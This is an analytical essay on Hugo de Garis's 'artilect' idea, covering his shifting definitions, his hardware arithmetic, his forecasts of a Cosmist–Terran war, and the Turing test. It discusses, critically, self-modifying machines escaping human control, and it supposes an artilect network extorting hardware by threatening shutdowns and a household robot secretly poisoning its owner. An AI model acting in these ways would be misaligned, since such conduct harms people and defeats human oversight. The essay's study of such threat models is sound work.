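# The artilect and the threshold of general machine intelligence that makes it a political issue

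## What the word "artilect" means

An artilect is a hypothetical machine intelligent enough to raise the question of whether human beings should remain the dominant species on Earth. The word is short for "artificial intellect". Hugo de Garis, a researcher who tried to build artificial brains, introduced it in 1989. He predicted that the question would dominate world politics in the 21st century, with one camp, the Cosmists, wanting to build artilects and another, the Terrans, wanting to stop them.

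De Garis was born in Sydney in 1947, studied mathematics and physics, and earned a doctorate in artificial intelligence in Brussels in his forties. He then ran a "Brain Builder Group" at a research institute in Kyoto, moved to Utah State University, and by 2008 was directing an artificial-brain project at Xiamen University in China.

De Garis gave several definitions of his word "artilect", and they differ on how intelligent a machine must be before it raises the political question of who runs the planet. The threshold lies somewhere between a pocket calculator, which doesn't raise that question, and a machine trillions of times cleverer than its makers, which plainly would.

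### The coinage and its forerunner

The word first appeared in the summer 1989 issue of *AI Magazine*, where de Garis (1989), in *What If AI Succeeds?*, defined it as "artificial intellect, ultraintelligent machine". In the abstract, he forecast that computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has real ones within one human generation, and that researchers would have worked out how to use all that capacity "in brainlike ways" within two. He therefore treated building the hardware and learning to use it as separate achievements, though he did not always keep that distinction later. In the same issue, *Vol. 10 No. 2* (1989), Hans Berliner reported that the chess computer Deep Thought had won an intermediate prize on the way to beating the best human players.

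The second half of the gloss comes from an earlier writer, I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In 1965 Good published a paper on what he called the first ultraintelligent machine, meaning a machine that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Good reasoned that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

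Good's definition requires the machine to beat the cleverest person at everything. De Garis kept Good's idea of an intelligence explosion but dropped this requirement. He used the phrase "Ultra Intelligent Machine" in the subtitle of his next paper on the subject, though he did not list Good among its references.

### A machine beyond control

De Garis wrote that next paper, *The 21st. Century Artilect*, in May 1989, and a philosophy journal published it the following year (de Garis, 1990). In it, an artilect is by definition both highly intelligent and "beyond our control". The second condition is unusual because people normally define a kind of machine by what it can do, rather than by whether its makers can control it.

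Some of de Garis's contemporaries expected artilects that would docilely obey human commands, but he replied that such machines "are not artilects according to my conception of the word". Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which have built-in laws against harming people, are excluded for the same reason. De Garis accepted that engineers would build totally obedient machines with obvious signs of real intelligence, but they were not his subject. He worried about a machine smart enough to modify itself, which he named the "Darwinian artilect".

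A machine that modifies itself escapes human control because people aren't intelligent enough to foresee what a given change will do, and can only watch the results. The machine tries out changes on itself, or on parts of itself, and keeps the ones that work. The smarter it becomes, the better and faster it redesigns itself, so its progress may compound until we are to it as mice are to us. The "moral circuits" that make it well disposed towards us may change along with everything else. An initial code of good conduct, whether Asimov's or anyone else's, is also part of the structure that the machine can alter.

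De Garis noticed that any machine must have some top-level structures that do the judging, with nothing above them to judge them. If the machine rewrites those structures, it is unclear by what standard the new version would count as an improvement. He tentatively suggested that the standard might have to be survival, as it is in biology. He reasoned that experimental offspring that never die use up scarce resources, so the artilects would have to ration their experiments, replace old versions with new ones, or emigrate into space.

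The same difficulty could support nearly the opposite conclusion. A machine with no standard for judging changes to its own highest goals has a reason to leave those goals alone. De Garis did not consider this, which matters because his case for danger depends on the goals drifting. He could reply that his machine makes random changes without deliberating first. But then it is less clear why such an intelligent machine would improve itself so carelessly.

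Defining artilects as "beyond our control" has another drawback. It makes it true by definition that people cannot control artilects, but whether people can control very capable machines is a question of fact. De Garis left that question open when he granted that intelligent machines can be obedient. The criterion is also hard to apply, because a machine that has obeyed for ten years may be docile or may not yet have had occasion to refuse. An engineer can at least check whether a machine rewrites itself.

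### From dumb robots to gods

Twelve years later the emphasis had changed. In his book *The Artilect War*, De Garis (2001) introduces the word as shorthand for "godlike massively intelligent machine", by which he means a machine trillions of trillions of times above the human level. The glossary, however, lists three equivalents, "artificial intellect", "artificial intelligence" and "massively intelligent machine". These are not synonyms, since a chess program is artificial intelligence but not a massively intelligent machine.

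In the rest of the book, his use of the word is closer to the glossary's definition than to the opening's. He says the first artilects will be "very primitive". Early ones may be "just dumb robots", which people might at first treat as slaves. Manufacturers will test household artilects thoroughly and make them as friendly as possible. He promises to pass on news of artilects from around the world, though they were still primitive, which implies that some already existed in 2001. Yet in an earlier chapter he laments that nobody will build true artilects in the 30 or 40 years he has left. He also coins "smartilect" for the really smart kind, a word he would not have needed if every artilect were godlike.

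The role of self-modification also changed. In 1990 it was what made a machine an artilect. In the book, human engineers build the first artilects, and only later, more sophisticated ones carry out their own evolution, so self-modification is a later stage in the development of artilects and no longer defines them.

De Garis keeps the idea of loss of control in the book, but he now attributes it to the builders' own methods. He expected them to evolve the circuits of an artificial brain instead of designing them. They would generate many random variants, keep those that perform best, alter the survivors slightly and repeat. Engineers can get working circuits this way without understanding them. If people make artificial brains this way, the brains will be unpredictable from the time they are built, well before any machine redesigns itself.

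One of de Garis's correspondents still used the older definition. This reader asked why anyone would consider making artilects if they are by definition beyond human control, and why not stop just short of making them. De Garis printed the letter in the book and, without disputing the definition, replied with reasons for wanting to build artilects anyway. Perhaps he never gave up the 1990 definition and only stopped writing as if it were true.

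De Garis uses the word in the same loose way in *The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper that shares the book's title. He describes artilects as godlike from the first page, but he puts the heading "Artilects Get Smarter Every Year" over a passage about consumer products whose intelligence is still catching up with ours.

### Is there a lower bound at human level?

None of these texts sets a minimum level of intelligence for an artilect. The 2001 book comes closest, in a remark about scanning a human brain and copying its contents into a powerful computer. De Garis says that such a computer might become an artilect "by virtue of having a human brain equivalent inside it". This implies that human-level intelligence is enough to qualify, but not that it is necessary.

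Other passages rule out human level as the minimum. In the glossary he discusses the climbing time, the years between the first signs of machine intelligence and its runaway growth. He mentions the first "interestingly" intelligent artilects and then "artilects of human level intelligence", which arrive some years later. The earlier machines are therefore artilects too, although they are less intelligent than humans. Elsewhere he describes a transition phase in which artilects are roughly our equals. He expected it to be brief, since a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person would go from ordinary human intelligence to genius within an hour.

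Other people's definitions also vary. *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997), a mailing-list post about an interview with de Garis, takes artilects to be "super-intelligent AIs". Wiktionary's entry *"artilect" meaning in English* defines the word as a supposed artificial intelligence that "may outstrip its human creators in mental capability". The word "may" means that a machine could qualify without having outstripped anyone yet. *Artilect*, an entry on World Wide Words, a website about English vocabulary, defines artilects more loosely still, as "devices that exhibit autonomous learning behaviour". The entry gives Sony's robot dog Aibo as part of the reason for the revived interest in thinking machines, and under its definition a toy that learns tricks could count as an artilect. It also mentions de Garis's plan for a robot with the intelligence of a kitten, which it calls "hardly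 threatening to humanity's dominance as yet".

The sources differ on how capable a machine must be to count as an artilect. In the low sense, an artilect is any brain-like machine that learns, even a quite stupid one. In the 1990 essay, it is a machine that modifies itself and has escaped control. In the high sense, it is a godlike machine. A claim such as "artilects threaten the species" is plausible in the high sense but silly in the low one, so anyone quoting de Garis has to say which sense he meant.

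De Garis often marked the difference with an adjective. The Terrans, for example, fear artilects "in a highly advanced form." The *threshold of concern* is the level of machine capability at which a given author, law or company calls for a serious political or safety response. De Garis's threshold lies somewhere within the range of machines he called artilects, so a machine can be an artilect without reaching it.

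### The hardware arithmetic

The claim that artilects could stand "trillions of trillions" of times above people looks like a way of saying "very much". It is in fact the result of a calculation. In the 2008 paper de Garis begins with the brain. It has about 10¹¹ neurons (a hundred billion). Each connects to roughly 10⁴ others, which makes 10¹⁵ connections, or synapses, and each synapse signals at a maximum of about 10 bits per second:

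10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 10 = 10¹⁶ bits per second.

For the machine, he extrapolated Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. He followed it down to the point where a single atom stores one bit, which he expected by about 2020 (commercial chips came nowhere near it). An object that fits in the hand contains around 10²⁴ atoms and so would store 10²⁴ bits. If each atom can switch between 0 and 1 in a femtosecond, which is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, then the object processes

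10²⁴ × 10¹⁵ = 10³⁹ bits per second.

De Garis rounds this up to 10⁴⁰. Ordinary circuits packed that tightly would explode from their own heat, so he assumed a style of computing called reversible, which never erases information and can in principle run almost without heat. That would also allow solid, three-dimensional machines of any size, up to and including asteroids. For the asteroid he gives 10⁵² bits per second without showing the steps. The ratios to the brain are then

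10⁴⁰ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 10²⁴ for the handheld machine, and 10⁵² ÷ 10¹⁶ = 10³⁶ for the asteroid.

The first is a trillion trillion and the second a trillion trillion trillion.

The inputs are rough. He put the number of neurons in the brain at a trillion in 1990, ten billion in 2001 and a hundred billion in 2008. In the book he estimated that an asteroid could hold 10⁴⁰ bits. If each bit switched once per femtosecond, that would come to 10⁵⁵ bits per second, a thousand times the later figure. These discrepancies don't weaken his argument much, because 10³⁶ divided by a thousand is still 10³³.

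It is more telling that he once made the comparison by another route. In 2001 he allowed a trillion bits for simulating one neuron and asked how many brains would fit into the asteroid:

10⁴⁰ ÷ (10¹⁰ × 10¹²) = 10¹⁸.

That is a million trillion brains, which is a million trillion times smaller than the ratio in the 2008 paper, even though the object is the same. The two figures differ because one calculation counts stored brains and the other counts switching events. Neither calculation gives a reason to choose one count over the other as the measure of "times more intelligent".

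A bit rate measures switching events whatever they accomplish, so a machine that flips its atoms at random scores as high as one that proves theorems. Ability can also grow far less than speed. If a chess program tries every line of play, with about 35 possible moves at each turn, making it 10²⁴ times faster lets it see between fifteen and sixteen moves further ahead, counting each side's moves separately. That would be a formidable improvement, but nobody would call the program 10²⁴ times better at chess.

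The phrase "times as intelligent" also has no settled meaning. IQ does not supply one, because an IQ score places a person relative to other people, with 100 as the average. A score of 140 doesn't indicate twice as much intelligence as a score of 70.

De Garis supplied the best counterexample when he noted that the top supercomputers of 2008 came close to his figure for the brain's processing rate but were "far from being intelligent by human standards". His own laboratory had already given him a smaller example. By his account in the 2001 book, the computer he had commissioned in Japan could handle 75 million artificial neurons and had the processing capacity of about 10,000 personal computers, but his team was using it to evolve small circuits for tasks such as detecting whether a line was moving up or down. He admitted that the artificial brain itself had yet to be designed.

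De Garis believed that building an artilect would take a theory of intelligence as well as hardware. Colleagues had accused him of assuming that hardware was enough, and he replied in the book that he was open to their objection but that it would not change his thesis much. He argued that nature assembles molecules into intelligent beings, so it can be done, and science will sooner or later learn how. He admitted that this was far off. In an interview in *Hugo de Garis*, a profile on the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's website, he says that "we still haven't a clue how the brain works". He thought molecular-scale tools would change that, and that the new neuroscience would produce what he called an "intelligence theory", an explanation of why one brain is cleverer than another that was good enough for engineers to build from.

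To explain how the theory would take us beyond human intelligence, de Garis imagined a graph of IQ against whatever features of the brain turn out to go with high IQ, such as the number of connections per neuron in certain regions. Engineers would then extend the line. This is the weakest step in the argument. Every point on the graph would come from a human brain, and a trend that holds between an average person and Einstein may flatten out or reverse soon after Einstein, or it may continue. We could not tell which from the data, and we certainly could not use them to extend the line by 24 powers of ten.

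In the 2008 paper, de Garis conflates mental capacity with processing rate. He says he will prove that artilects will have "mental capacities" trillions of trillions of times above ours, but he derives only a raw processing rate. He adds that a godlike machine would result if people can make the hardware intelligent using principles from neuroscience. That condition is reasonable, but he omits it from his opening claim, which is the part people tend to quote.

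The book contains a bolder version that relies on quantum computing. A register of N quantum bits can hold a blend of 2ᴺ ordinary states, and with N at 10⁴⁰, de Garis concluded that his own numbers were far too small. But measuring such a register yields only one result, and the known large speed-ups apply to particular kinds of problem, so the number of states is not a measure of general computing power, let alone intelligence.

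### Neighbouring terms

The intelligence theory does not yet exist, and developers built present-day AI systems without it. This is partly why the later debate uses different vocabulary from de Garis's.

*General intelligence* is the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Deep Thought played chess well but had almost no general intelligence. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is a machine with roughly human breadth and ability. There is no agreed definition, because people disagree about how close "roughly" has to be, whether the comparison is with a typical person or an expert, and whether physical work counts.

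A *superintelligence* is a machine that far exceeds the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Good's ultraintelligent machine is an early version of this idea, and de Garis's asteroid is an extreme case. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge expected that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

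Artilects have no fixed place in this series. In the low sense of the word, a machine can be an artilect long before it is an AGI, but in the 1990 sense even a superintelligent machine would not be one if it did what people told it to.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with one another or with people. Its advantage over a bit rate is that it measures what a system achieves, but it does so only for the tasks in the set. A system may do well on those and badly on others that look much the same.

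*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, that is, to adjust the numbers inside a neural network using a vast quantity of examples. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. De Garis's figures are rates, not totals. A computer that performs 10¹⁶ operations a second performs about 3 × 10²³ in a year. Some lawmakers use training compute as a stand-in for capability because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. But two models with the same total can differ widely in what they can do, because a better training method gets more out of the same amount of compute.

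### Where, how, and what then?

The question of when machine intelligence becomes a political issue combines three questions. The first is where the threshold lies, which could be at human parity, self-modification, or some level of danger. The second is whether anyone can tell that a machine has crossed it. The third is what would make the public or a government act, which may have little to do with the first two.

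De Garis gave no fixed answer about where the line falls, and he offered little more than a name for the measure, the "AIQ", or artificial intelligence quotient. He imagined people calling for a limit on their robots' AIQ, set high enough for the machines to be useful but low enough for them not to be threatening, and the United Nations trying to ban machines above a humanly safe level. But he never said what an AIQ test would contain, and without one nobody could draft such a ban or inspect a laboratory for breaches of it.

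He was more definite about what would move people. They would react to what they could see for themselves in the machines they had at home. But a machine's visible cleverness does not determine whether it meets the criterion in the 1990 essay. A talkative household robot might alarm millions of owners while obeying every instruction, and so not be an artilect in that sense. A machine that rewrites itself in a closed laboratory might fully meet the definition without anyone outside knowing about it.

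The most complete proposal in the book came from the reader who wanted to stop just short of the artilect, rather than from de Garis himself. The reader suggested putting the machine in front of a mirror and destroying it if it recognised its own reflection. This sets the limit at self-awareness and provides both a test and an immediate response. The test is poor, because a programmer could write a robot that passed it but could do almost nothing else. De Garis objected instead that many Cosmists would call destroying the machine murder.

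## When de Garis expected politics to react

De Garis expected people to start fighting over artilects while the machines were still less intelligent than their owners. In *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, an interview for Vice, Bayley asked him whether the threat came from the way the technology divides people. He rejected the *Terminator* films' picture of humans against machines, because "people will become alarmed before the machines get really smart".

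De Garis's threshold for political concern is below human-level intelligence and depends on what ordinary people can see. A machine that far surpasses humans would come much later, if at all.

### From household robots to a ban

The 2001 book has the fullest version of the story. In it, de Garis supposed that within about a decade millions of people would own robots that talked quite well and cleaned, taught, minded the baby or kept them company. A few years later the owners would replace them with models that understood more and gave better answers, much as they had replaced their personal computers in the 1980s and 1990s. After a few rounds of this, the more reflective owners would notice that each generation of robots was closer to them in intelligence than the last. De Garis called this the narrowing of the "IQ gap".

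De Garis expected people to laugh at the early conversation machines, which would speak like small children at best. After a series of improvements, owners would ask, "Just how smart will they let these machines get?" Priests and speakers at local meetings would take up the subject. National politicians, most of whom would at first regard it as science fiction, would follow once it was popular enough to be safe.

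De Garis expected governments to do nothing at first, because the machines would be useful, nobody would have been hurt, and people get used to a threat that is always there. He thought the mood would change when the machines' performance started "getting close to that of human beings". Governments would then set up advisory boards, Terran groups would sabotage the companies building the machines, and the leading researchers would get bodyguards. Even at this stage, most people would grudgingly accept smarter machines, provided the machines hurt no one.

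De Garis then expected something to go wrong. He cited Murphy's law, arguing that once artilects are smart enough to do something really bad, one of them eventually will. He doubted that it would happen first in people's homes, since manufacturers had too much to lose and would make household robots physically weak, though a weak robot could still poison the drinks. Soldier robots might get out of control, or a jolt to the stock market might put millions out of work. A network of artilects might threaten to switch off millions of machines unless its programmers gave it the hardware it wanted. De Garis expected worse incidents to bring louder demands for a ban, and thought the United Nations would probably try to forbid artilects above a "humanly safe" level of intelligence.

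De Garis did not expect the ban to come quickly or to work well. By then the world economy would depend on smart machines, so a ban might take a series of incidents. A country that stopped would lose sales to one that carried on; his example was Japan, with Korea and China catching up. If a person could build an artilect in a basement, democracies would have to spy on their citizens to enforce the law. He still thought every country would probably adopt the Terran position eventually. The Cosmists would then go underground and later into space, perhaps disguised as an asteroid-mining company, with a secret weapon to protect them, and war would follow when people on Earth found out.

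In the 2008 paper, de Garis tells a shorter story that leaves out two of these steps, the accident that turns opinion and the ban. The gap narrows, political parties form, and the general alarm rises "to the point of panic". People assassinate company heads and burn down robot factories. The Terrans then seize a world government and begin killing Cosmists.

In the paper, people react politically once machines come close to human intelligence, whereas in the book that closeness makes them uneasy but they act only after somebody has been harmed. I find the book's version easier to believe, because it explains why people would put up with a machine that is merely clever. But it weakens the link between political reaction and human-level intelligence. A trading program could wreck a stock market without being able to hold a conversation, so a serious incident might happen long before machines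 came close to human intelligence.

### A limit on "AIQ"

After the accident, the public in the book presses politicians to stop companies from making machines more intelligent than the ones they already make. This would set the limit at whatever level the technology had reached by that day. Elsewhere in the book, people ask instead for a cap on AIQ, deliberately chosen to keep the machines both useful and safe.

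There may be no limit on machine intelligence that would satisfy both the owners and the Terrans. In the glossary, de Garis says that a conversational robot, or "talkie", must have almost human-level intelligence to be really effective and popular. He also expects public unease to rise sharply at that level. To succeed, one of the main products of his imagined industry would therefore need the same level of intelligence that frightens the public.

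We also lack an equivalent of the IQ test for machines. A human IQ score is informative because people who do well on one part of the test tend to do well on the others, so the total helps predict how they would do on tasks the test leaves out. We can't assume this about machines. The robot that poisons its owner needs to know some chemistry and hide its plan, and it might manage both with a poor average score.

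Enforcing a freeze would still require measuring intelligence, because an inspector would have to decide whether next year's model was more intelligent or just faster and cheaper. Banning all new models would avoid that decision, but de Garis does not suggest it. In the 1990 essay he had already imagined a worldwide ban on development "beyond an agreed point", also without saying how anyone would identify the point. His best resource was the "intelligence theory" he hoped for. In the 2008 paper, neuroscientists develop it before the debate begins to rage, so it might have supplied a scale in time, but he never connected it to the problem of measurement.

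De Garis also expected steady pressure against any limit. He used "creeping Cosmism" to describe nearly every institution's desire to make its computers "just a little smarter" to solve some problem, and "Terran problem" to describe industry leaders' fear of losing sales and political influence under a global limit. In the 1990 essay, the armed forces refuse to stop in case the other side builds smarter soldier robots.

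### Climbing time

One reader told de Garis that his factions might never have time to form. If electronic brains improve exponentially, the reader argued, the machines will have shown whether they are hostile before the Cosmists and Terrans finish arguing. De Garis wrote that this question made him think harder than any other he received.

His answer depended on the length of the climbing time, from first signs to runaway growth. If it was less than about five years, he thought, the debate would have no time to develop and there would be no artilect war. There might instead be a war between people and artilects, which people would have no chance of winning. If it was ten years, the debate could start, intensify and end in war. He estimated that the public and governments would take five to ten years to "really get moving" once they saw real intelligence in household products.

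He used a list of doublings to illustrate the danger of starting late. A quantity that starts at 0.1 and doubles at every step reaches only 12.8 after seven steps, so someone watching would see little reason to hurry, but after seven more steps it has passed 1,600.

De Garis was confident that the climb would be long, although his estimates vary. In the glossary he wrote "a good 10 years, and probably a lot longer", and in his reply to the reader he said decades. In both places he reasoned that engineers would have to copy the brain, and that neuroscientists would work out its wiring only piece by piece. This reasoning would no longer hold if engineers found another route to intelligence. He admitted that he might be wrong even about the brain, and that a machine that needed only a few of the pieces to take off could escape human control "in seconds".

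De Garis did not notice a further difficulty. He said that the research laboratories would be a decade or more ahead of public awareness. If the climb takes ten years from the first signs in the laboratory, the laboratories will have reached the top by the time the public sees those signs. To give people their five to ten years, the climb would have to last 15 to 20. De Garis would reply that researchers have a duty to warn everyone early, as he tried to do. But he also predicted that a public with no evidence of real intelligence would think the researchers were crying wolf.

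De Garis put dates on many of these steps, in the book and elsewhere. In the book, he predicted that the market for brain-based computers would pass a trillion dollars by 2020. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), an essay from the same year, he predicted that people would spend "hundreds of trillions of dollars a year" on them within 10 to 20 years, which is more than the entire world economy produces. He made another forecast in *The Coming Artilect War* (2012), an article that a blog republished. Danaylov (2012), in *Hugo de Garis on AI*, reported that de Garis expected the subject to be mainstream by 2014 because of a Hollywood film he was advising and another that Steven Spielberg was planning.

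| Prediction | Date given | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Vigorous debate among intellectuals | 2000–2010 | de Garis, 2001 book |
| The artilect debate on everyone's mind | Within a few years of 2001 | de Garis, 2001 essay |
| Species dominance a mainstream issue | By 2014 | Danaylov |
| Brain-based computers worth over a trillion dollars worldwide | By 2020 | de Garis, 2001 book |
| Hundreds of trillions of dollars a year spent on brain-based computing | Within 10–20 years of 2001 | de Garis, 2001 essay |
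| Well-developed nanotechnology | About 2020–2030 | de Garis, 2001 book |
| Artificial brains among the world's biggest industries | By 2030 | *The Coming Artilect War* |
| Start of the climbing time | Not before about 2030 | de Garis, 2001 book |
| A global government | Likely by mid-century | de Garis, 2008 paper |
| Runaway growth in machine intelligence | Not for about 50 years from 2001 | de Garis, 2001 book |
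| Artilect war | Late 21st century | de Garis, 2001 book |

The later dates are not fully consistent. The glossary allows for "interestingly" intelligent artilects from about 2030, while the reply to the reader says that real achievements in artificial brains will not even begin for at least 50 years.

### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

The Cosmists think that human concerns are trivial in a universe with a trillion trillion stars, and that our destiny is to build something able to explore and understand it. De Garis expected Cosmism to become a religion for people who could not believe in the older ones. He defended it with a story about a visitor who comes to Earth three billion years ago and alters all the bacteria so that they can never evolve into anything larger. Plants, animals and Beethoven would then never have existed. He argued that if this would have been a tragedy, stopping evolution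 at the human level would be one too.

The story suggests that something of value might be lost if nobody built artilects. But it doesn't establish how much harm would be justified to build them, and unlike the bacteria, the people who would be harmed can object. Three of the six Cosmist arguments in the 2008 paper (human curiosity, commercial momentum and military rivalry) are reasons to expect that somebody will build artilects, not reasons to want them.

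The Terrans argue that the only way to eliminate the risk from artilects is never to build them. Advanced artilects might come to regard people as pests, and their behaviour will be unpredictable because their circuits are evolved. Testing them in the factory doesn't help if the test itself is dangerous. The Terrans also complain that the Cosmists are gambling with other people's lives. Moving the experiments to a distant planet would not change this, they argue, because the artilects could come back.

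I think this last complaint is the Terrans' best argument. The demand for zero risk is harder to defend, because enforcing it is also risky. De Garis's Terrans are willing to kill a few million Cosmists to protect billions of people. But if he is right about the war, it will kill billions too, and a Terran who believed him would have to weigh those deaths against a chance of extinction that nobody has quantified.

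The third group, the Cyborgs, want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. Some hope this will end the quarrel, since there would be no opposing sides if everyone converted. De Garis called that naive, because it would work only if everyone converted at the same rate. He asked readers to imagine a mother who adds a grain of advanced computing material to her newborn's brain. Nearly all of the child's thinking would then take place in the grain, and a Terran would think she had in effect killed her baby. He concluded that cyborgs would bring the war closer. They also complicate his account of how people become alarmed. It relies on people seeing the machines catch up, but a cyborg with an implant of a few cubic millimetres would look like anyone else.

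In the book, de Garis says that he is publicly Terran and privately Cosmist, and in the 2001 essay he writes "I'm both". He thought it premature to stop research, because artificial brains would do so much useful work over the next 30 to 40 years. He thought humanity should be ready to decide once they "really do start becoming smart" and threaten to become much smarter, and should begin the discussion well before that. Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?*, a summary of his 2026 interview with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, describes him as still torn. Current AI systems impress him, but he doubts that people can guarantee long-term control over machines that improve themselves.

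De Garis justified raising the alarm by comparing AI researchers with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s. In the 1990 essay, he says that when physicists first split the uranium atom, very few of them thought hard about what life would be like in a nuclear age. He wanted his colleagues to do better, and his model for them in the book is Leo Szilard, a physicist with political as well as technical talent.

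The comparison is a good argument for listening to specialists, but it gives less support to the rest of de Garis's theory, because the public did not see the atomic bomb getting closer year by year. Most people learned that it existed when the United States dropped one on Hiroshima. Szilard's career also shows that warning about a weapon can encourage people to build it. He helped write the 1939 letter that alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of a German bomb and encouraged the American effort to build one.

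### The votes at his talks

At the end of his talks, de Garis asked the audience to vote. As worded in the 2008 paper, the question was whether they personally felt that humanity should build "these godlike massively intelligent machines", despite the risk that the machines might decide to wipe us out. He had expected about 10 per cent to say yes, but the results were around 50/50, 60/40 or 40/60. He took this as a sign that the conflict would be especially bitter.

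The votes are weak evidence of public opinion. People who attend a lecture on godlike machines are not typical, and these listeners had just heard a speaker who finds both sides compelling. De Garis does not say how many audiences he asked or how many people voted. He also asked about a risk without saying how large it was, so a listener who imagined one chance in a million was answering a different question from one who imagined one in three.

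Even if we take the figures at face value, they don't support his conclusion. He noticed that most people were, like him, highly ambivalent. In the 2007 interview *Hugo de Garis*, he says that most individuals are about evenly split in their own sympathies, and he expects a very bitter global civil war as a result. But if most people are nearly undecided, an audience will divide about evenly, as tossed coins do. People who could easily have voted the other way are unlikely to fight a war of extermination over the question.

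In the book, however, de Garis has a "gut feeling" that the majority will side with the Terrans when it really matters, because fear is such a powerful emotion. If he is right, the even split at his talks is a poor guide to how people would divide in the crisis.

### Billions of dead

De Garis called the expected death toll "gigadeath". He estimated the toll by extending a graph of deaths in major wars. The version in the 2008 paper shows 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic wars, 20 million for the First World War, 50 to 100 million for the Second, and "Billions" for the artilect war.

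The result depends on which curve we draw. Take 75 million for the Second World War and date the three wars to about 1810, 1916 and 1942. Deaths then rose 75-fold in the 132 years from the first to the last. If they keep multiplying at that rate for another 148 years, a war in 2090 would kill

75 million × 75^(148/132) ≈ 9.5 billion people.

But if deaths rise by the same *number* each year, which is about 0.56 million, the answer is

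75 million + (148 × 0.56 million) ≈ 158 million people.

The first answer is 60 times the second, and three points are too few to determine which curve to use. The multiplying curve is also very sensitive to the starting figures. With 50 million deaths in the Second World War it gives about 4 billion, and with 100 million it gives about 17 billion, roughly twice the number of people now alive.

The graph also leaves out the Taiping Rebellion in China, which by common estimates killed 20 million people or more, half a century before the First World War. It leaves out the period since 1945 too, in which no war has come near the death toll of the Second World War. Including either would make the trend much less regular.

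De Garis didn't need the graph to show that a future war could kill billions. His 1990 essay already treats a nuclear war on that scale as possible, and existing weapons are better evidence for it than a line through three points. A graph of casualties also can't show why people would fight a war over artilects. De Garis expected one because he had a "gut feeling" that two sides who hate each other and have the same weapons will fight a major war. Yet he repeatedly compares the dispute over artilects to the one between capitalism and communism, which also divided the world into hostile camps with nuclear weapons but never led to a third world war between them.

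### Kurzweil, Finney and Goertzel

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil expects the rise of artilects to be good for humanity. De Garis reports in *The Coming Artilect War* that Kurzweil thought the side with artilects would be so much more intelligent that it would win a war in a "quick no-contest battle". De Garis partly agreed, and replied that the Terrans would therefore have to strike first, during a "window of opportunity" when the two sides had comparable intelligence.

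This reply gives his political threshold an upper limit. The conflict has to start after people notice the machines catching up and before the machines overtake them. But the Terrans would need to know when they were about to be overtaken, and without a measure of machine intelligence they could only guess. If they struck too soon they would kill millions of people for nothing, but if they waited too long they would lose. Terrans who cared only about survival would presumably strike early, perhaps against machines that were no threat.

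Kurzweil's other answer is that people and machines will merge. In Wired's *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders and AI ethics*, he says this has already begun, because our devices are "brain extenders" that make us smarter. If people improve along with their machines, the gap may not close in the way de Garis imagined. The point is reasonable for phones, which people adopted willingly and can put down. But it does not answer the objection about unequal rates, since de Garis's Terrans are the people who refuse to merge.

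Finney raised a more practical doubt in 1997, when de Garis was working on an artificial brain of a million neurons. He remarked that de Garis had "a ways to go before his machines take over". De Garis could have accepted that the threshold was far off, since he expected the work to take decades. Finney's comparison with the roboticist Hans Moravec challenges him more. Moravec also imagined advanced machines leaving for space, but he expected a period of stability in which they left the Earth alone while their skills matured. On that view, people and very capable machines could coexist for some time without a war.

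The AI researcher Ben Goertzel shares the Cosmist aim of creating minds greater than ours, but he expects it to happen peacefully. He and de Garis discussed AGI at the online event Future Day in 2025 and again the following year. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Ben Goertzel responds*, their second conversation was about whether an artilect war is inevitable and whether humanity should accept becoming the "number two" species. Goertzel also discussed whether a superintelligence would be indifferent to us or compassionate.

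A compassionate superintelligence would remove the Terrans' main fear, but it would arrive too late to prevent the war de Garis predicts. His Terrans have to decide while the machines are still near human level, before anyone can observe how a superintelligence behaves. To change their minds, Goertzel would need to give them a reason to trust the machines in advance.

Years of living safely with steadily smarter machines might provide one. De Garis considered a similar case in the book, in which artilects improve so gradually that people get used to them, and the artilects eventually leave the planet. He called it "definitely a plausible scenario", but rejected it because he could not believe that responsible Terran leaders would accept the risk. But the politicians in his story ignore the risk until voters force them to act, which happens only after a machine has done serious harm.

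## Conversation as the sign: the Turing test

De Garis's robot owners would have judged their machines largely by talking to them. People judge one another the same way, without training. Few of us can check a proof or review a computer program, but almost anyone can tell whether an answer is sensible, evasive or odd. *AI and its consequences for the written word* points out that a chatbot also creates a feeling that someone is there, which a computer printing thousands of correct decimals rarely does.

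Machine intelligence may become a political issue when ordinary people notice it, and conversation is the ability they are most likely to notice. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test based on conversation in 1950, and for decades many people treated passing it as the mark of machine intelligence. In 2025 researchers reported that a machine had passed.

### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, started from a party game. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who questions both and receives typed answers. The man tries to make the interrogator mistake him for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He put this question in place of "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss.

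A machine therefore passes if it fools people as often as the man does, but Turing did not say how often that is. Researchers now mostly use a simpler version, in which a person and a machine both claim to be the person. The machine passes if interrogators pick it as the person half the time, which means they do no better than guessing.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) distinguishes this prediction from the criterion for passing, but people often confuse the two. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed because it fooled a third of the judges. That is more than the 30 per cent implied by Turing's prediction but well short of one half.

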